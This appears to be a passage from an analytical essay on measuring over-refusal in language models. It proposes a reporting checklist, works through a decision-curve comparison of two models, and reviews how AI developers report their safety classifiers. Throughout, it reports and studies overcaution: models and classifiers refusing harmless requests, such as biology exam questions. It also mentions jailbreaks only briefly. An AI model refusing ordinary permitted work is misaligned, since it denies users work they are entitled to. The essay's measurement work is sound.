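Anonto and colleagues looked for models that accept one wording of a harmless request but refuse another. They took 2,000 requests from three over-refusal benchmarks, generated five rewordings of each, and kept about 10,000 prompts after filtering for similar meaning, different wording and an intermediate safety score. For every refusal, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, then calculated a confusion score from differences in how the model processed the refused and accepted prompts.

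Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But 40.88% of Mistral's refusals had a confusion score of at least 0.75, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's.

The hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for the other model, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average. The accepted prompts could also come from a different original request, so a high score doesn't prove that the model contradicted itself. A more direct measure would be the share of requests for which a model refuses some wordings and answers others. In the tests of dual-use prompts by Uppaal and colleagues described earlier, about 26% of the sets of five wordings got a mixture of safe and unsafe responses.

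Rewordings are useful for finding such inconsistency, but five rewordings of one request are not five independent tests. If a model always treated them alike, 10,000 prompts built from 2,000 requests would contain only 2,000 observations. Kaur gives the standard adjustment:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of wordings per request and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same request. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 prompts are worth about 3,300. The interval around a 4.7% over-refusal rate then widens from ± 0.4 to ± 0.7 points. The more consistent a model is, the less each additional rewording adds.

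A bootstrap can handle this by resampling whole requests with all their rewordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. Allowing for them can more than triple the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations.

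OR-Bench has this structure too, because Cui and colleagues rewrote each harmful seed prompt into as many as five harmless ones. The audit's interval of ± 0.20 points for Falcon's over-refusal rate is therefore probably too narrow. Even if all five rewrites of a seed always got the same response, the interval would widen only to about ± 0.45 points, far less than the 8.67-point gap between Falcon and Qwen. Related prompts are a bigger concern in the harmful set. Cui and colleagues added rewrites that failed their safety check to the pool of toxic prompts, so some of the 655 may be variants of one another. If the 655 provided only as much information as 400 independent prompts, the upper limit on Falcon's harmful compliance rate would rise from 0.46% to about 0.75%.

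## What a published comparison should contain

Readers need more than a published error rate to put an interval around it or correct it for a judge's mistakes. Several of the comparisons so far needed a figure that a paper had left out, such as the number of prompts on which both models failed.

Medical researchers address reporting gaps by agreeing on checklists. STARD, which a group led by Patrick Bossuyt updated in 2015, covers studies of diagnostic tests. Its items include a cross-tabulation of test results against true diagnoses, confidence intervals, and an explanation of any cut-off, including whether researchers chose it in advance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, includes the reasons for using each performance measure and lists clinical usefulness as one thing to measure. Neither checklist requires a decision curve. The guides by Vickers and colleagues explain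 what a curve needs, most importantly a range of thresholds that doctors and patients could reasonably hold.

### A minimum report

For refusals, a usable comparison needs at least these nine items:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | Readers can't calculate intervals or notice a wrong denominator, like the 450 that seems to lie behind the audit's XSTest rates. |
| Sources of the requests | A rate from prompts written to provoke refusals passes for the rate that ordinary users experience. |
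| The judge, its labels and its error rates | A difference between judges, which was tenfold for Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, passes for a difference between methods. |
| Strictness setting, with version and date | A sterner system prompt passes for a better method. |
| Prevalence scenarios | The mix of prompts in the test set stands in for real traffic. |
| Threshold range, with reasons | Readers can't tell whether the winning method suits anyone who shares their view of the harm. |
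| Both default strategies | A method that is worse than none can win, as OLMo-2-7B did among the content moderators. |
| Decision curve with intervals | A lead that rests on one harmful answer looks as solid as one that rests on thousands of refusals. |
| Results by type of harm | Good results on shoplifting hide bad ones on nerve agents. |

To compare two methods, researchers need only publish four counts for the harmful prompts: how many both methods failed on, only the first failed on, only the second failed on, and neither failed on. With the same four counts for the harmless prompts, readers can calculate both error rates, a paired interval, and net benefit at any prevalence and threshold. If some responses are scored as partial answers, researchers need to publish a few more counts.

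Researchers have most of the items a published comparison should contain by the time they finish testing. Measuring the judge's error rates takes extra work, because people have to label a sample of each method's responses. Researchers also have to use judgment to choose the ranges for prevalence and thresholds, and they should write both ranges down before they see any results.

### A specimen for two models

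The example below compares Falcon3-7B with Qwen-2.5-7B for a general chatbot whose main risks are fraud, theft and ordinary hacking. The test results come from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, with counts reconstructed from its published rates. The prevalence and threshold ranges are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | One setting per model, with randomness off |
| Harmless requests | 80,359 OR-Bench prompts that a model wrote to sound dangerous, so ordinary users should see fewer refusals |
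| Harmful requests | 655 OR-Bench prompts, which give no evidence about attackers who retry |
| Wrong refusals | Falcon 7,610 (9.47%), Qwen about 643 (0.80%), number in common unknown |
| Harmful answers | Falcon 0 (95% interval 0% to 0.56%), Qwen about 1 (0.004% to 0.85%), none in common |
| Judge | Llama-3.3-70B, which counted safe answers to harmful requests as correct; its error rates on these responses are unknown |
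| Prevalence | 0.1%, 1% and 5%, all assumed |
| Threshold range | 1% to 10%: a fraud victim loses far more than a refused user, but few people would turn away more than 99 honest users to stop one fraud |
| Types of harm | Ten categories, with about 65 harmful prompts each if evenly split |

The next table gives nine points on the decision curves, per 10,000 requests. Refusing nothing scores zero throughout.

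| Prevalence | Threshold | Refuse everything | Falcon | Qwen | Qwen's lead over Falcon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | −90.9 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 (8.5 to 9.0) |
| 0.1% | 5% | −515.8 | −39.8 | 5.8 | 45.6 (44.5 to 46.7) |
| 0.1% | 10% | −1,100.0 | −95.1 | 1.1 | 96.2 (93.9 to 98.6) |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 8.5 (7.8 to 9.1) |
| 1% | 5% | −421.1 | 50.7 | 95.7 | 45.0 (43.7 to 46.3) |
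| 1% | 10% | −1,000.0 | −4.2 | 91.0 | 95.2 (92.8 to 97.6) |
| 5% | 1% | 404.0 | 490.9 | 498.4 | 7.5 (4.0 to 10.5) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0 | 452.7 | 495.2 | 42.6 (38.8 to 45.7) |
| 5% | 10% | −555.6 | 400.0 | 490.8 | 90.7 (86.5 to 94.4) |

Qwen is better than Falcon and both defaults in every row. Allowing for related prompts would widen the intervals somewhat but not change the order in any row.

Judge error is a bigger worry, because Qwen's lead could disappear if the judge missed some of Qwen's harmful answers. The lead is most vulnerable in the row with 5% prevalence and a 1% threshold, where Qwen would lose if it had given about 11 more harmful answers than Falcon. The choice of harmless prompts also matters. The two models would be nearly tied in that row if both refused ordinary requests only a tenth as often as they refused OR-Bench's prompts.

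Qwen's lead over refusing nothing is also fragile in one case. At 0.1% prevalence and a 10% threshold, the lead is only 1.1, even if every harmful request would get a harmful answer when not refused. If only half would, Qwen scores −3.9 and the developer should refuse nothing.

Results by type of harm are the weakest part of the specimen. A category with no failures on 65 harmful prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as 4.6%, so the result is too uncertain to support a claim about a specific harm such as fraud. A benchmark meant to support such claims needs several hundred harmful prompts in each category.

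### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of these requirements because in the summer of 2026 Anthropic published several figures about one safety method and changed the method at least twice. It released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker Claude model often answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

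Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger than in any earlier launch. Besides catching more harmful requests, the margin protects against narrow jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the requests just inside the boundary, and with a wide margin those are still nearly harmless. A test made only of plain prompts would count the harmless requests the margin blocks but would not measure its protection against jailbreaks.

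The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was to delay it for weeks or months. Anthropic was in effect comparing its classifier with refusing everything, and even a crude classifier can be better than that if it lets people use the model for other subjects.

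At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Apart from the problem of counting by session, this figure combines correct and mistaken blocks. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful. Trigger rates of 4% and 0.2% would both fit Anthropic's statement, but at 4% at least 97.5% of the triggers are mistakes, while at 0.2% as few as half might be.

#### An outside test with 120 questions

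The anonymous and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports counts from a test of Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 (36%).

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
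| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate for high school biology was probably above 78% at the time.

The evidence for the other conclusions is weaker. The author expected the safeguards to block virology questions, and excluding those questions, the safeguards blocked 32 of 105, or 30%. The author stresses that they blocked high school biology questions more often than virology questions, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The questions were the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample, and each came with the same short instruction in the same program. Anthropic could also have changed the classifier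 the day after the test.

Five of the eight subjects are close to fields that the safeguards cover, so the 36% is not an estimate of how often Fable 5 refused ordinary users. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless requests concerned biology, chemistry or medicine, and the safeguards blocked 71% of those, as in this test, but no other harmless requests. They would then block 1.4% of harmless requests overall, so the test is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%.

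Despite its faults, this anonymous page includes more of the minimum report than Anthropic's announcements do. It gives counts, names the source of the questions, compares two models under identical conditions and lists the files needed to repeat the test. However, the test included no harmful requests, so it can't show what the blocks achieved.

#### The July and August updates

Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier in July, after the Amazon report, but did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocked. Its success rate of over 99% against the reported technique does not mean that the harmful compliance rate was under 1%, because according to the company, the technique only unlocked routine defensive work.

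Even a rough false-alarm figure would have helped. If the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.1% of a million coding requests a day, it would cause about 1,000 more wrong refusals. Someone with a 0.1% threshold would want it to prevent at least one more harmful answer a day in return.

In August, Anthropic changed the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. That is good news for anyone asking about a blood test, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better. Suppose Fable 5 receives 20,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the launch classifier blocks them all. Two very different updates would cut the fallbacks by 85%:

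| | Launch classifier | More accurate update | Careless update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 100 | 99 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,900 | 2,901 | 2,985 |
| Total fallbacks | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The careless update unblocks 85% of requests at random. It avoids 199 wrong refusals for each additional harmful request it lets through, which would be a terrible trade-off if the harmful requests were about biological weapons. Only the number of harmful requests blocked distinguishes it from the accurate update.

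The real update was probably much closer to the accurate one. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, retrained it, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But "generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time, and for the worst harms that difference matters more than all the fallbacks avoided.

Anthropic also defines a false positive as a block on content it did not mean to cover. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain covered, so if a vaccine researcher asks an innocent question about a virus, Anthropic counts the block as correct. The same block would be an error under the over-refusal rate, which depends on whether the request is harmless. Fallbacks could therefore fall by 85% with almost no change for professional biologists.

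The public record on Fable 5's classifiers comes to this:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which safeguards triggered, at launch | Under 5% |
| Blocks on the technique Amazon reported, July | Over 99% |
| Change in biology fallbacks, August | About −85% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | Not given in the June or August post |
| Share of harmful requests missed, by type | Not given in either post |
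| Numbers of test requests | Not given in either post |
| Share of traffic that is harmful | Not given in either post |

The top three rows are not enough to draw a decision curve, whatever threshold and prevalence a reader assumes. Anthropic could have filled in most of the other rows from the tests it must have run before each update.

### How to score a fallback

When Fable 5 hands a request to a weaker model, the user gets an answer from a model they didn't choose. Outside testers disagreed about how to score these answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted them as Fable 5's. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, where Fable 5 came first with 64.9.

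Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable 5's scores with and without fallback answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with fallback answers included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered at least 37.6% of the questions in Fable 5's place.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reports separate pass rates for the two models. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These rates are consistent only if Opus took over about 15% of tasks, yet the paper reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The two figures may count tasks differently, and raw counts would show whether they do.

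Each method is useful for a different purpose. Someone deciding whether to subscribe wants to know how good the answers are, whichever model writes them. Someone studying the classifier wants to know how often it blocks harmless requests, and a good fallback model would hide that. Customers who use the model through Anthropic's API also get an outright refusal unless they turn fallback on, so the same classifier can make the model much less useful to them.

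A net benefit calculation can give a fallback its own value, as it can a partial answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when tested separately, about 69% of Fable 5's rate on the tasks it completed itself. A harmless request that falls back might therefore lose around 31% of its value, so 100 such fallbacks would count as about 31 wrong refusals. This is a rough estimate because the two models did not complete the same tasks.

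Fallback models can also give harmful answers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Fable 5.1, notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Counting every fallback as a prevented harmful answer would have missed all of these attacks, so judges need to read the answer that the user finally receives.

The same post points to a better way to measure how much safeguards reduce performance. In September, Anthropic published a benchmark table that included Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although according to paddo the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Running harmful requests through both models would show how much the safeguards reduce harmful responses,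 which could then be weighed against the 5.1-point loss.

### Refusals in recent system cards

Developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use these documents to discuss both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, but they summarize the results in ways that make it nearly impossible to compare companies.

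| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, cybersecurity tests | Refuses malicious requests "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses more often than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No critical jailbreak found | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but safeguards likelier to trigger than Opus 5's |
| GPT-6 Astra | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
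| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Text safety score 1.17 points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash | Unjustified refusals 0.84 points worse |

Anthropic describes the Sonnet 5 results as mixed, which is fair because the new model is better on one type of error and worse on the other.

Fable's refusals come from both the model and its classifiers, which further complicates its results. In the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Students who used Fable 5 for biology that summer had a very different experience. For the next version, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of the safeguards that the public gets with Fable. Those results are informative about the model, but a developer choosing Fable needs the error rates of the whole system.

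OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. If both differences are larger than chance would explain, readers can choose between the two models without setting a threshold. But the overview gives no rates, so readers can't use it to choose between Astra and another company's model.

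OpenAI does give refusal rates for one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If one request in a thousand were an attack of this kind, someone with a 1% threshold should accept up to about 3.2 percentage points of extra over-refusal for that improvement. OpenAI's claim about harmless requests suggests that the actual increase in over-refusal was smaller, perhaps zero, but confirming this would require the corresponding refusal rates on harmless cybersecurity questions.

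Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports both errors, but only as changes from the older model. Both error rates rose, as the table shows, so the older model did better on both in these tests. Google still describes the two models as performing similarly, which may well be right. If the over-refusal rate was about 5%, reliably detecting a rise of 0.84 points would take about 11,400 prompts per model, and Google's own reviewers found that most of the flagged losses were false positives or not egregious. But without the rates themselves, readers can't tell whether unjustified refusals rose from 1% to nearly 2%, which would be a large change, or from 20% to 21%.

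Reports on newer models still describe safeguards more fully than their effect on harmless requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on misuse safeguards with headings for coverage and resistance to attacks, but none for harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let the company offer Fable to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two differ only in how permissive their safeguards are. That makes them well suited to the kind of comparison in the specimen.

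Strictness can also vary between users of one model. OpenAI has trained Astra to be able to apply a more conservative boundary to accounts flagged as high risk. A single pair of error rates would combine results from those accounts with everyone else's, so a report should give results for each setting and the rule for assigning accounts to it. The report should also record when a setting changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, and the same format would suit classifiers that companies retune every few weeks.

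### Objections to publishing more

Companies may worry that detailed error rates would help attackers. Harmful compliance rates for narrow types of request could show where a model is weak, and a comparison of models would show attackers which one to try first. But an attacker can already learn a lot by sending a few hundred requests, as in the anonymous test, which used harmless ones. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing counts without the prompts, using broad categories, and fixing any serious weakness before publishing. For the most dangerous categories, they can give the details only to outside testers, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already tested both the old and the new Fable 5 safeguards.

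Secrecy is a poor explanation for the gaps described above. Anthropic published how often its July classifier stops a particular attack, and OpenAI published how often Astra refuses a set of jailbreaks, but neither gave the rate of wrong refusals, which is much less useful to an attacker. A detailed list of blocked questions might reveal where a classifier's boundary lies, but an overall rate of wrong refusals on high school biology questions would not.

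Some developers will try to choose thresholds that favor their own method. But at 1% prevalence, Falcon's developer could win the specimen comparison only by claiming that a harmful answer is more than 5,400 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and would have to defend that claim for fraud and theft. Prevalence is easier to manipulate because outsiders have little data on it. But with a 1% threshold, Falcon wins only if more than 35% of requests are harmful, which would be an odd assumption for a general chatbot.

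Fixing the ranges before testing makes such choices harder, and an industry body could set common ranges for each type of harm. Publishing the raw counts is a better protection because anyone can then redo the calculation. Developers who report only accuracy or F1 are making the same choice, but less visibly.

Busy readers will want a single number, but a nine-item report can instead give them one sentence: "At 1% prevalence, Qwen is better than Falcon for any threshold above 0.019%." If a single number is unavoidable, wrong refusals avoided is probably the easiest to understand. At 1% prevalence and a 5% threshold, choosing Qwen over Falcon is equivalent to avoiding about 855 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests. The report must give the prevalence and threshold with that number, because at 5% prevalence and the same threshold it is about 808.
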